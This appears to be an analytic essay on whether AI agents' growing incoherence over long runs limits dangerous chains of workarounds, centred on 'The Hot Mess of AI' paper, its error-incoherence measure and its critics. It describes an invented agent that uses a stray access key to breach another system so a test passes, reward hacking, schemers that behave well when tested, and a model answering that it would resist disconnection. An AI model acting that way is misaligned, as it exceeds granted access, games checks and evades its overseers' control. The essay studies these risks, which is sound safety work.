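# Incoherence and derailment as a brake on dangerous chains of action in long AI agent runs

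## The argument, and what "coherence" means in it

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a file, receives the result, and then chooses the next action. Companies use agents for work that takes many steps, especially programming. One task can take hundreds of actions, any of which may change something outside the model. Some AI safety researchers worry that an agent on an ordinary task could work around one obstacle after another and end up having done something dangerous that nobody planned. One reply is that such a sequence will rarely get far, because agents become less coherent the longer they reason and act, and so lose track of what they are doing before they cause much damage.

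The strength of this reply depends heavily on what "coherent" means. People use the word for at least four different properties, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about the others.

### Runs, workarounds and chains

A run is one attempt by an agent at a task, from the first instruction to the last action. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this a "trial" in its definitions for testing agents. It calls the complete record of a trial, including tool calls and intermediate results, a "transcript" or "trajectory". Testers give an agent the same task several times because its output varies from run to run.

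A workaround is an action that gets past an obstacle in a way the people responsible for the agent did not intend. Many workarounds are harmless, and some are welcome. Anthropic mentions one that failed an evaluation as written but gave the user a better solution. A chain is a series of workarounds in which each makes the next possible.

Suppose a company tells an agent to repair a program until it passes a test. The agent cannot get the test to pass because the result depends on a setting in a second system that it cannot access. While looking for the cause, the agent reads files outside the project and finds an access key that an engineer left there years ago. It uses the key to log in to the second system and changes the setting. The test then passes, but several other programs relied on the old value.

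Reading the stray file let the agent log in, and logging in let it make the change. The instruction mentioned none of this, and the agent need not have started with a plan to break in. It could have got there by finding a way around each obstacle as it came up.

Derailment is the point at which a run stops making progress towards any goal it was pursuing, as when the agent logs in to the second system and then lists the same directory forty times. Drift is a gradual departure, within a run, from the original goal or its constraints. For example, the operator's first message tells the agent to stay inside the project folder, and 150 actions later the agent's choices no longer reflect that order, although nobody withdrew it. A run that has drifted may still be making excellent progress towards some goal. Drift can therefore start a dangerous chain of actions that derailment would have stopped,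 so calling both "losing coherence" groups a cause of the danger with a protection against it.

*The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes*, a forum post by a self-described newcomer, proposes a mechanism for something close to drift. The model takes in a constraint early on, but the constraint loses its influence over thousands of tokens (the word-fragments that models read and write) of other work. The post proposes testing for this by repeating the constraint immediately before the harmful action. If the agent then refrains, the constraint had lost its influence. The author expects this mechanism to explain most incoherent failures but has not run the test. The post distinguishes two other failures that leave the same setting altered. In one, the agent never looks up what else depends on the setting, though a single query would have shown it. In the other, the agent takes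 everything into account and makes the change anyway, because training left its values badly calibrated for such a case.

### The argument in six premises

Spelled out, the case for incoherence as a protection goes like this:

1. Danger reached by workarounds takes many successive steps.
2. An agent's conduct becomes less coherent as a run lengthens.
3. A run that loses coherence either ends or wanders harmlessly.
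4. So few runs reach anything dangerous.
5. Few dangerous runs mean little total danger.
6. All of this continues to hold as AI systems improve.

In the invented case, the agent had to carry out several workarounds in the right order before it could change the setting (premise 1). By the time it had the key, its conduct would usually have started to become incoherent (premise 2), and it would then have stopped or changed something unimportant (premise 3). Therefore, out of many agents that meet the same failing test, only a few would change the setting (premise 4). The company could tolerate those few (premise 5), and next year's agents would be no worse in this respect (premise 6). Premise 4 is an intermediate conclusion that depends on the first three premises unless someone finds separate support for it.

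The six steps are a reconstruction. The nearest published argument is in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), where Hägele, Gema and colleagues report that models' errors become more random as reasoning and action lengthen. They expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The six premises extend this forecast from the kind of failure to the amount of danger, and Hägele and colleagues give little sign of wanting to go that far. Their blog summary illustrates incoherence with an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry and lets the plant melt down. In that example, the derailment causes the harm. An earlier version of the summary, quoted in the forum critique *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, included the line "Incoherent AI isn't safe AI", which directly contradicts premise 3.

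Even so, people can easily slip into the stronger reading. Tech Policy Press' *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* describes the paper's claim as "poised to move into governance discussions", and an official who hears that advanced AI will fail incoherently may well conclude that it will fail safely.

### Four properties under one word

Soon after *The Hot Mess of AI* came out, one of the paper's authors conceded that the word "coherence" had misled readers. In a reply beneath *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the author suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name for what the team had measured. The author also listed two meanings the team had not studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single transcript go together. The everyday sense, pursuit of a single goal, is a fourth. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", but the abstract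 on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, still uses "incoherence".

**Making few errors** is ordinary accuracy, but what counts as an error depends on the target, and a chain of workarounds has two. The login was an error by the standard of the developers, who wanted the agent to stay out of the second system, but it was a correct and competently executed step in the chain. An agent can therefore make fewer of the mistakes that would stop a chain while making just as many of the mistakes its developers care about. When someone says that agents fail more often on long tasks, how reassuring that is depends on which mistakes they counted.

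**Making the same error across repeated attempts.** To observe this property one has to give the same model the same task many times. Hägele and colleagues borrow the standard statistical split:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the part of the error that is the same on average over repeated attempts, and variance is the part that differs from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, a number from 0 to 1. If the right answer to a multiple-choice question is A and the model picks C in all thirty attempts, its error-incoherence is 0. If its answers vary among A, B and C, the number is higher. The team divided by total error so that it could compare the kinds of errors strong and weak models make, regardless of how large their total error is, which means a model can become more accurate and more error-incoherent at the same time.

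**Making consistent errors within one run.** A single transcript is enough to judge this kind of coherence. Suppose that early in its run the agent mistakes the second system for a disposable test copy. Because of that mistake, it logs in without hesitation at action 40, skips the backup at action 60, and overwrites the setting at action 90. The three errors have the same cause and lead toward the same outcome. Another agent might make three unrelated errors, such as mistyping a path, misreading a date and forgetting a file. Repeating the task would not tell the two agents apart, because the first might start from a different mistake next time and act on it just as consistently.

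**Pursuing one goal throughout a run** is closest to what most people mean by coherence, and it is the hardest sense to measure. A commenter on the same critique describes it as being "well-orchestrated" and asks how far the parts of a system are out of step with each other, how much small rearrangements would improve it, and whether all its activities make sense as work towards the same purpose. The commenter's example is Google, which is probably less coherent in this sense than it was with ten employees, but far more capable. The commenter suggests "relative coherence" for how well a system orchestrates its parts compared with what small rearrangements would allow, and "absolute coherence" for its ability to put many things together at all. A system can have low relative coherence and still get a great deal done.

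A chain of workarounds requires only a little of this last property. The agent in the invented case had no larger plan than making the test pass, and it had to hold that goal only while the chain lasted. It could have worked aimlessly for the first hour and forgotten everything in the third. The second system would be protected only if the agent couldn't hold a goal for the length of a chain, which is a much stronger condition than being unable to hold one for a whole long run.

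### Hard cases

Take a program that always gives the same wrong answer. Put in the agent's place, it would reply "no fault found" whatever the test returned. It makes nothing but errors, it makes the same one on every attempt, and its errors within a run are perfectly consistent. Its error-incoherence is 0, so on that measure it is as coherent as anything can be. It pursues no goal in any useful sense, since it would never change what it does in response to an obstacle, and it would never get as far as the key. The critique raised this case as an objection, and Sohl-Dickstein, another of the paper's authors, accepted it: a broken model of this kind does count as coherent. (He did not accept the companion example of a rock, since a rock has no training objective to measure its errors against.)

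The program also shows why it is awkward to read bias as misalignment, as the paper does when it introduces the measure. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a lack of propensity. Sohl-Dickstein replied that he found the intended meaning unclear. The program fails every time because it can do nothing else, whereas an agent that picks up the stray key in every run fails, by its developers' standard, because it tends to pick up keys. Both have an error-incoherence of 0, but only the agent is a danger to the second system.

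The opposite case is a player whose best strategy is to randomise. *Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019) gives the example of a penalty kick. The kicker wants to shoot to the side the goalkeeper does not choose, and the goalkeeper wants to dive to the side the kicker does choose. In the only equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, each chooses left or right with equal probability. A kicker who plays this way may shoot left in one match and right in the next, so an observer who had marked "left" as the correct answer would find high variance even though the kicker's aim never changes.

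Icard sets out in detail a well-known objection to randomising. If the kicker has any definite estimate of what the goalkeeper will do, some fixed choice has at least as high an expected value as a coin flip, so the coin never strictly helps. This limits how often random behaviour is the best policy, but it doesn't affect the point about coherence, because a kicker who flips a coin is still trying to score. Icard also gives a defence of randomising that the objection doesn't defeat. An agent with limited memory can do provably better with a source of randomness than without one, even if it is ideal in every other way. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, some randomness in the choice of actions helps it find better options than the ones it already knows. Similarly, an agent stuck at an obstacle will be more likely to get through if it tries a different way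 round each time, which will make its attempts vary a lot.

Now suppose the agent reaches the same breach by a different route each time. In one run it finds the key in an old file, in another it tries the manufacturer's default password, and in a third it copies a login token from an error log. Every run ends with the altered setting. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes outcome consistency from trajectory consistency. Outcome consistency is whether an agent consistently succeeds or fails at repeated attempts at the same task. Trajectory consistency is whether it takes similar paths, both in how often it uses each kind of action and in what order. This agent has complete outcome consistency and very little trajectory consistency.

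Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence on the outcome of a task, so this agent scores 0 if the recorded outcome is the breach. Someone who compared the transcripts action by action would call the same agent incoherent. This variety makes the second system harder to defend, since revoking the old key stops only one run in three. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* adds that varying sequences of actions make it harder to audit whether an agent has complied with its rules.

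A small change to this case matters more for the argument than the case itself. Suppose that the agent reaches the breach in only one run out of a hundred. Record a breach as 1 and no breach as 0, with 0 as the result the developers wanted, and use squared error, as Hägele and colleagues do for coding tasks in which each unit test passes or fails. The average outcome is 0.01. Bias squared is then 0.0001, variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, and total error is 0.01, which gives an error-incoherence of 0.99. In general, if a share *q* of runs ends in the breach, the result is

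*q*(1 − *q*) / *q* = 1 − *q*

So any rare breach scores as almost pure variance. The figure is 0.99 whether the agent stumbled on the setting by accident or worked towards it over eighty well-chosen actions, because the formula doesn't include what happened during the run. Sohl-Dickstein holds that a deceptive schemer, a model that hides a goal of its own, would show up as bias because it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers do not want. By this arithmetic, that is true only of a schemer that succeeds in most of its runs, and one that rarely gets the chance would score as mostly variance.

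### Which property each premise requires

Premise 1, that danger takes many successive steps, is a claim about locks and permissions and doesn't involve any kind of coherence. But it determines how many steps an agent has to stay coherent for, and that number may be small. If the engineer had left the key inside the project folder, the agent would have needed one fewer workaround.

The meaning of "coherence" starts to shift in premise 2. "As a run lengthens" describes a change within one run, so the premise requires that accuracy, or the agent's adherence to its goal, gets worse between the early actions and the late ones. Error-incoherence is measured by comparing separate attempts. It could rise with length even if no attempt got worse as it went on, because longer tasks may offer more ways to go wrong.

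Sohl-Dickstein does connect the two. The critique's question was why anyone should feel reassured by a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, whose error-incoherence is very nearly 1. He answered that this would be a much better position to be in, because it would suggest that a goal the model was not trained to pursue would vary across instances and over time. Variation across instances is close to what error-incoherence measures. Variation over time is a conjecture, which he supports by pointing out that error-incoherence rises with sequence length. The agent with three routes shows how the conjecture could fail, because separate attempts can differ in every detail while each one keeps to its goal from start to finish. He also makes an exception for goals that training instilled. If training rewarded the agent for passing tests by whatever means, going after the key may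 be what it learned to do.

Sohl-Dickstein notes that the measure is separate from how self-consistent successful trajectories are. This is another gap, and it affects the runs at issue. In the invented case the test passed, so a grader that checked only the test would record a success, with no error to divide into bias and variance.

Premise 3 requires that an agent lose its goal and that what follows be harmless. None of the four properties concerns harm. Drift does not satisfy the premise, because a drifted run carries on. Errors that share a source do not satisfy it either. The agent that has mistaken the second system for a test copy makes one mistake after another, and each takes it nearer to overwriting the setting.

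Premise 4, that few runs reach danger, requires agents to make errors by the standard of the chain. It is a claim about a rate, which error-incoherence does not measure. Premise 4 does not strictly depend on premises 2 and 3, which helps the argument. An agent that never loses its goal may still fail to find the key, or find it and get the login wrong. Incompetence would keep the second system safe just as well as incoherence would, but it is less comfortable to rely on because every developer is trying to make agents more competent.

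Premise 5 infers little danger from few dangerous runs. That inference requires knowing how many runs there are and how much harm each can do, and neither number can be worked out from an agent's conduct. Consistency across attempts does affect how the harm is spread. If every copy of an agent makes the same error, testers have a fair chance of seeing it before release, and one repair may fix it in all of them. But if only one run in ten thousand fails, and each failure is different, testers will probably see none, and fixing any they do find will prevent only a fraction of the rest.

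Premise 6 requires a separate forecast for each property that the earlier premises use, and these forecasts may differ. Hägele and colleagues say that total error falls as models grow, with both bias and variance dropping, and that they are interested in the composition of that error. Sohl-Dickstein adds that the leading laboratories work very hard to reduce the overall error rate but make no meaningful effort to influence how the error divides. Suppose that over two years an agent's error on some long task falls from 0.2 to 0.002 while its error-incoherence stays at 0.9. It would be accurate to report that the agent's errors are as incoherent as before. But if the errors that disappeared were those that used to stop a chain, such as failed logins or losing track of the task, far more runs would now reach the second system, and the error-incoherence measure would not show this change.

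## Whether errors become more random as runs lengthen

Most of the evidence for premise 2, that an agent's conduct becomes less coherent as a run lengthens, comes from a single line of research. It began in 2023 with a small survey about intelligence and led to the experiments in *The Hot Mess of AI*. These experiments give good reason to think that errors vary more on longer tasks, but only one of them, on a toy problem, directly tested the separate question of whether an agent gets worse during a run.

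### The survey of 2023

Sohl-Dickstein thought many fears about advanced AI assume that a very intelligent machine will single-mindedly pursue one well-defined goal, and he set out to test that assumption. His own guess, which he called the hot mess theory of intelligence, was that greater intelligence usually goes with less consistent behaviour. Neither intelligence nor coherence has an accepted measure, so he asked people to judge both.

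Fourteen people Sohl-Dickstein knew took part, all with a background in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed a total of 60 entities, made up of machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence (one person did two of these jobs). Nobody ranked both properties, and Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the raters his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models, each considered separately, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

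The raters largely agreed about intelligence, but their coherence rankings differed wildly, and Sohl-Dickstein warned that they may have read the question in different ways. The wording made this likely. It asked how well the entity's behaviour fits "a single fixed utility function" (a way of scoring outcomes that the entity tries to maximise), how well it matches a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A commenter beneath *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that this conflates at least two notions. A smoke alarm fits a single utility function very well because there is so little behaviour to explain. A hospital that treats patients, trains doctors and runs drug trials fits one badly, although these activities may support each other. A rater thinking of self-sabotage would have no reason to rank the hospital as less coherent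 than the alarm.

Sohl-Dickstein himself raised the related possibility that clever creatures such as crows may be as coherent as sea anemones, and only look less so because people understand fewer of their actions. He called the study a pilot and its results suggestive.

Even if the raters were right, lower coherence need not mean less danger. Sohl-Dickstein estimates an entity's effective capability as its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If the total rises tenfold while the fraction halves, the entity becomes five times as effective. According to the critique, coherence as the raters understood it is unrelated to the ability to cause harm, and using the survey as a separate line of evidence is "unserious". That is harsh on a study that its author presented as a pilot, but the survey does very little to support premise 2. The raters judged each entity's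 behaviour as a whole, so their rankings do not show whether its third hour of work is worse than its first.

### How the experiments measured randomness

Hägele and colleagues used repeated sampling instead of opinions. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA, which covers difficult science, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. Some worked as agents on SWE-bench, repairing real software faults, and unit tests (small automatic checks of the code) determined whether each repair worked. The models also answered safety questions from Model-Written Evals, such as how they regard being disconnected.

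The team collected at least 30 attempts at each question. For GPQA and MMLU, it used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three attempts per set, so part of the variance it measured comes from sensitivity to the prompt.

The basic split, error = bias² + variance, needs a definition of error. The main multiple-choice results use one based on probabilities:

Error = KL(y ‖ f̄) + average of KL(f̄ ‖ f)

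Here *y* gives probability 1 to the right option and 0 to the others, *f* is the set of probabilities the model gives in one attempt, and *f̄* is a geometric average of *f* over the attempts. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first is the bias term and the second is the variance. For a set of questions, error-incoherence is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors.

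Hägele and colleagues also ran the analysis with squared error, which is easier to follow by hand, and found the same patterns. The figures below come from applying their squared-error formula to four invented models on a question with four options, not from the paper's results.

| Answers over many attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same wrong option every time | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
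| Right option 40%, each wrong option 20% | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.6 |
| Right option 90%, one wrong option 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| Right option 90%, wrong options 3.3% each | 0.2 | 0.013 | 0.187 | 0.93 |

The model that splits its answers 40/20/20/20 is wrong 60% of the time. Each wrong answer is off by 1 on the correct option and by 1 on the chosen option, so its squared error is 2, and the average squared error over all answers is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The model's average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The squared bias is the squared distance from there to the correct answer (1, 0, 0, 0), which is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.48. The remaining 0.72 is variance, so variance's share of the error is 0.72 / 1.2 = 0.6.

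The last two rows are the ones relevant to dangerous chains. Both models are right 90% of the time, but one makes the same mistake whenever it fails, while the other picks a different wrong option each time. They score 0.9 and 0.93, even though most people would call the first model's errors much more consistent. The invented agent that reaches the breach in one run out of a hundred scored 0.99 for the same reason, and it would still score 0.99 if it took the same route to the breach every time.

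Over a set of questions, error-incoherence depends heavily on where the errors fall. Suppose two models each average 90% correct on the same ten questions. The first is always right on nine of them and always picks the same wrong option on the tenth, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second is right 90% of the time on every question and otherwise picks one particular wrong option for each, so its error-incoherence is 0.9. A high score therefore mainly means that the model's errors fall on questions it sometimes gets right.

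Thirty attempts per question are enough to estimate how random a model's errors are across a large set of questions. Hägele and colleagues checked this by having o3-mini attempt each GPQA question 100 times, and the averages stabilized after about 30 attempts. They add that 30 may not be enough for an individual question. A failure that occurs in 1% of attempts has about a 74% chance of not appearing in 30 attempts.

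### Longer tasks and more scattered errors

In their main experiment, Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, or by how many actions it took on SWE-bench, and divided them into groups of equal size. Error-incoherence rose from the groups with the shortest runs to those with the longest across their tasks and models, but at different rates. On SWE-bench, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose fastest, while o4-mini's started higher and rose more slowly. On GPQA, the level and slope were almost the same for Qwen3 models of every size, although the larger ones answered more questions correctly.

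Systematic errors can persist on long tasks. On GPQA, bias (systematic error) and variance (random error) both grew with the length of reasoning, and variance grew faster.

Safety questions without answer options had no correct answer to measure bias against, so the team converted each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and measured how far the vectors scattered. This scatter generally grew with longer reasoning. In a multiple-choice example about disconnection, which the team picked because its variance was among the highest, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers in almost every attempt. A model that alternates between accepting disconnection and resisting it is unpredictable, but it still resists about half the time.

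On SWE-bench, the team stopped a run after 250 messages or one hour. If a run reached the message limit, they recorded the tests as unchanged, so the faults the agent was meant to repair counted as unrepaired. All such runs look identical in the data. If an agent lost its way and ran out of messages in all thirty attempts, its results would have no variance and its error-incoherence would be 0. The case for incoherence as a protection relies on derailment, but derailment in every attempt would lower measured incoherence.

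### Is it length, or difficulty?

Models reason longer about hard questions. A critic can therefore say that the main experiment only rediscovers difficulty: harder tasks bring more mistakes, mistakes vary, and so the share of variance goes up. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that sorting by length implicitly sorts by difficulty, and accuracy did fall as questions got longer. (The difficulty labels that people had given the GPQA questions hardly tracked the length of reasoning, but different models tended to reason at length about the same questions.)

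They replied with a second experiment, which split the attempts at each question into those shorter and those longer than that question's median. Both groups therefore had the same questions and the same reasoning budget. The longer attempts still had substantially higher error-incoherence on both GPQA and SWE-bench. With thirty attempts per question, each group had only about fifteen, so the exact levels are less certain than in the main experiment, but the small sample affects both groups equally.

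This answers the objection about difficulty well, but the result is hard to use as evidence for a brake, because accuracy was about the same in the longer and shorter attempts. When a model picks one option, its squared error is twice its share of wrong answers. Equal accuracy then means equal total error, so if variance is higher, bias must be lower by the same amount. The longer attempts failed in more varied ways but about as often as the shorter ones, and a brake would need them to fail more often. In the main SWE-bench comparison, o3-mini's score rose with the number of actions, which Hägele and colleagues attribute to a weak model doing better when it engaged more with the task.

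The median split also cannot exclude the possibility that long attempts scatter because of how the question is built, whichever model answers it. On many questions, a short argument can make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long one can make any of them look plausible. Holding the question fixed doesn't help, because the range of answers an argument can support still depends on its length. If locked systems are built like such questions, agents that work on them for longer will also end up in a wider range of places, so it seems to matter little for prediction which explanation is right. But the scatter would then reflect the variety of possible outcomes, and would give no reason to think that the agent deteriorates.

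Difficulty might also cause both the long reasoning and the scattered errors, just as a student who takes twenty minutes on a five-minute question is often slow because they are stuck. The comparison of reasoning budgets comes closest to testing this, because the experimenters, not the model, changed the length. When they allowed more reasoning on GPQA, accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. So errors were more scattered when a model reasoned longer on its own, but a larger budget mostly did not have this effect. Hägele and colleagues think larger budgets probably improve backtracking and error correction, although the companies do not publish how the budgets work. As a sign of backtracking, they counted how often Qwen3 used the word "Wait" in its reasoning, and found no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA and a positive one on MMLU.

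An unusually long run is a sign that the outcome will be hard to predict, but these comparisons suggest that the length is at least partly a symptom rather than a cause. An agent given twice as many actions won't necessarily become incoherent.

### A toy optimiser, followed step by step

Premise 2 concerns change within a run, and one experiment followed runs from their first step to their last. Hägele and colleagues used a four-dimensional mathematical function shaped like a valley, much steeper in some directions than in others. A conventional program descended the valley in steps of fixed length. The team recorded 20,000 of these descents, each 4,096 steps long, and trained small transformers (the kind of network behind language models) to predict the next step from the current position. Each transformer then descended from 4,096 starting points, taking 2,048 steps from each without help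 from the program.

Error-incoherence rose steadily over the run in all the models. The smaller ones eventually could no longer follow the right path and stalled, which reduced their variance and left them at a lower plateau. As with the SWE-bench limit, a model that has stopped making progress scores as less incoherent than one that is still moving. The larger models followed the path for longer, with much less bias than the smaller ones but only somewhat less variance. Hägele and colleagues read this as a sign that models learn the correct objective faster than they learn to sustain a long sequence of coherent actions.

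This is the paper's most direct support for premise 2, but it comes from an artificial setting. The transformers were tiny, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. They saw only their current position, so their errors could not have been the kind of drift in which an earlier instruction loses influence after many actions. They also always took their most likely prediction, with no randomness. The variance here is variation across different starting points, whereas on GPQA it was variation across repeated attempts at one question.

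*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives the experiment almost no weight as a guide to superintelligent AI, because the small models' high bias came from lack of ability, not from an inclination to do something else. Sohl-Dickstein replied that scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls predictably as the model grows, often extrapolate from toy systems to intelligent models. He expects measured relations between kinds of error to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. Such extrapolation has a good record for total loss. It is much less secure for the ratio of two components of the error, which rose with model size in some of his team's experiments and fell in others.

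### Why longer runs might scatter more

Hägele and colleagues did not test a mechanism, but they suggest that variance accumulates over a sequence of actions unless something corrects it, and that real-world actions often cannot be undone.

A simple calculation, again not theirs, shows that this cannot be the whole explanation. Suppose each action adds a constant error *b* and a random error with variance σ², independent of the others. After *n* actions, the constant errors add up to *nb*, so bias² is *n*²*b*². The random errors partly cancel, and their variance is only *n*σ². Error-incoherence is then

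*n*σ² / (*n*σ² + *n*²*b*²) = 1 / (1 + *nb*²/σ²)

With σ = 1 and *b* = 0.1, this is 0.99 after one action, 0.5 after a hundred and 0.09 after a thousand. If errors only add up, they become more systematic as runs lengthen, because a small constant error eventually outweighs large random ones. For error-incoherence to rise, something else has to happen, such as the agent correcting its constant errors as it sees the results of its actions, or one random mistake leading to a situation where new and different mistakes are possible. Both are plausible for agents. Whether the trend continues in runs much longer than an hour would depend on which of them operates and how strongly.

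The other consideration caused more argument. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that each state leads to the next by a rule. Hägele and colleagues point out that systems which optimise a fixed loss have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems. Roughly, a dynamical system picked at random would have zero chance of being such an optimiser. They conclude that nobody should expect an AI to act as an optimiser without considerable effort.

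The critique called this a vacuous attempt to define superintelligence out of existence, and used a rebuttal generated by Claude Opus 4.5. The rebuttal was that systems that produce grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, but developers train systems towards useful, goal-directed behaviour rather than picking them at random. Sohl-Dickstein accepted this and said it was the point, because every interesting property takes work to achieve, including being an optimiser.

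Both sides agree on that much, but the argument doesn't predict how fast an agent should lose coherence or how long a run must be before it does. The critic added that the leading companies are already making the considerable effort, since they want systems that solve very hard problems over long periods. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a model trained to zero loss would both optimise perfectly and match its training goal perfectly, so the open question is what its remaining imperfections look like before it gets there. He also expects smarter models to act more like optimisers of the outcomes they were trained to achieve. This is a considerable concession about chains of workarounds, because it implies that if agents are trained to get a test to pass, later ones should be better at doing so.

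### The disputed results on model size

The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* reports that larger, more capable models were more incoherent in several settings, but the underlying results are mixed. For the Qwen3 models on MMLU, Hägele and colleagues grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. As model size increased, error-incoherence fell on the easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though the team describes the rise as noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell more slowly on the hard questions, so it made up a growing share of the remaining error there. Results for Gemma3 and Llama3 were broadly similar, except that Llama3's error-incoherence did not rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

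*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* criticizes the paper's abstract for selective emphasis. By its count, coherence stayed the same or increased with model size in most of the experiments. For Gemma3 on one of the benchmarks, error-incoherence fell in four of the five question groups and rose slightly in the fifth. It says some of the other upward slopes "look like noise."

Sohl-Dickstein answered that the verdict depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that two of the three settings in the paper's main comparison show a robust positive relation between intelligence and error-incoherence. Those two are the 2023 survey and the toy optimiser. The third, where the results were mixed, is the only one that tested full-sized language models on ordinary questions. It should probably count most for anyone interested in agents, and the critic has the stronger argument on this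 point. Sohl-Dickstein summarises the findings more carefully than the abstract does, saying that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors less incoherent on a fixed task.

The share of error that comes from variance can also rise while the amount of variance falls. Suppose a larger model cuts bias² on hard questions from 0.4 to 0.1 and variance from 0.4 to 0.2. Its error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.67, while its total error drops from 0.8 to 0.3. Sohl-Dickstein finds scattered errors reassuring in a system with a lasting aim of its own. An agent trying to make a test pass needs no such aim, and the drop in total error may well mean that it gets through more obstacles.

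The two sides disagree much less about length. Sohl-Dickstein calls the relation between task length and error-incoherence extremely robust, and the critic concedes that the paper could have honestly reported a result about length. In the paper's data, length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

### Averaging the randomness away

Combining the answers from several attempts is a well-known way to reduce variance. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 attempts by o4-mini at every GPQA question and averaged the probabilities over groups of up to 32 attempts. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as theory predicts, and the bias did not change.

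For the invented model that answers 40/20/20/20, using groups of 32 answers would reduce the variance from 0.72 to 0.0225 and leave bias² at 0.48, so error-incoherence would fall from 0.6 to about 0.04. The model's underlying tendencies would not change. An agent's incoherence therefore depends partly on the software around it, which its developers can change without training a new model.

Hägele and colleagues note that averaging over several attempts is impractical for agents that act in the world, since they can seldom undo an action, such as deleting a file, and try again. But an agent could still compare several plans before it acts, and the team expects other kinds of error correction to reduce error-incoherence too. If so, developers have both a way and a reason to remove the randomness in long runs, at least where it interferes with finishing the task.

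### Models that hide what they are doing

According to the critique, the paper also "basically assumes away" deceptive schemers. Sohl-Dickstein replied that they would show up as bias, but this is true only of a schemer that acts on its goal in most of its runs.

One reasonable argument supports him. A competent system with a settled wrong goal has no reason to vary its behaviour unless varying it helps, so errors that vary across attempts with no visible benefit are some evidence against such a goal. But this evidence covers only the situations that were measured. A scheming model that behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested would answer GPQA questions and repair code on SWE-bench as well as it could. Its scheming would add nothing to the measured bias or variance, and its remaining errors would be honest mistakes that vary across attempts as any other model's do.

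This dispute matters much less for workarounds than its prominence suggests. The agent that finds an old key while trying to get a test to pass isn't concealing a goal, so it could still reach the second system even if schemers were proven not to exist.

### What the authors changed

In response to the criticism, Sohl-Dickstein took responsibility for the blog summary, which the team had written much more hastily than the paper. A co-author agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence. Hägele and colleagues adopted the narrower term "error-incoherence" and toned down several claims in the summary. They changed "Our results are evidence" to "Our results are a piece of evidence", and replaced a denial of "supercoherence" at scale with the claim that larger models do not reliably make less incoherent errors. They kept the statement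 about long tasks, with a note that it is their most robust finding.

One change goes against the general direction of the revisions. The original list of implications ended with a warning that unpredictability is still dangerous and that industrial accidents can cause serious harm. The revised list replaces this warning with a paragraph on the method's limits. That paragraph usefully explains that the team could measure bias only on tasks with a well-defined target, which restricts what they can claim about open-ended goals. But the warning was the clearest safeguard against reading the paper as good news about safety, and readers of the summary now have to infer the danger from the nuclear meltdown example.

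### When the reward itself is wrong

Hägele and colleagues state one exception to their own forecast, and it covers many of the workarounds at issue. They divide bias into two parts:

Bias = Bias(mesa) + Bias(spec)

The first part is the average gap between what the model does and what its training rewarded. ("Mesa" comes from "mesa-optimiser", a trained system that is itself an optimiser.) The second is reward misspecification, the gap between what training rewarded and what the developers wanted. A more capable model does more exactly what training rewarded, which shrinks the first part but not the second, because the second lies in the reward itself.

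As an invented example, suppose the variance is 0.3, the first part of the bias is 0.3 and the second is 0.2, with both parts pointing the same way. Bias² is 0.5² = 0.25, and error-incoherence is 0.3 / 0.55, or about 0.55. Now suppose a better model cuts the variance to 0.003 and the first part of the bias to 0.03, while the second part stays at 0.2. Bias² is then 0.23² = 0.053, and error-incoherence drops to about 0.05. Nearly all of the remaining error is systematic, and it comes from the developers' mistake about what to reward.

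Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks involved no meaningful misspecification. They worry that where the training objective is poor, the error due to misspecification would dominate as the other terms approach zero. In the revised summary, they conclude that people should worry relatively more about reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way developers did not intend.

A workaround that satisfies a scorer fits this description. If training rewarded an agent whenever a test passed, by whatever means, then using a stray key to change a setting in another system counts as correct under that reward. Better training on the same reward would make the agent more likely to find such a key and less likely to make mistakes logging in, so separate runs would end more alike. Some of the 2026 incidents involved agents that attended to the scorer in this way.

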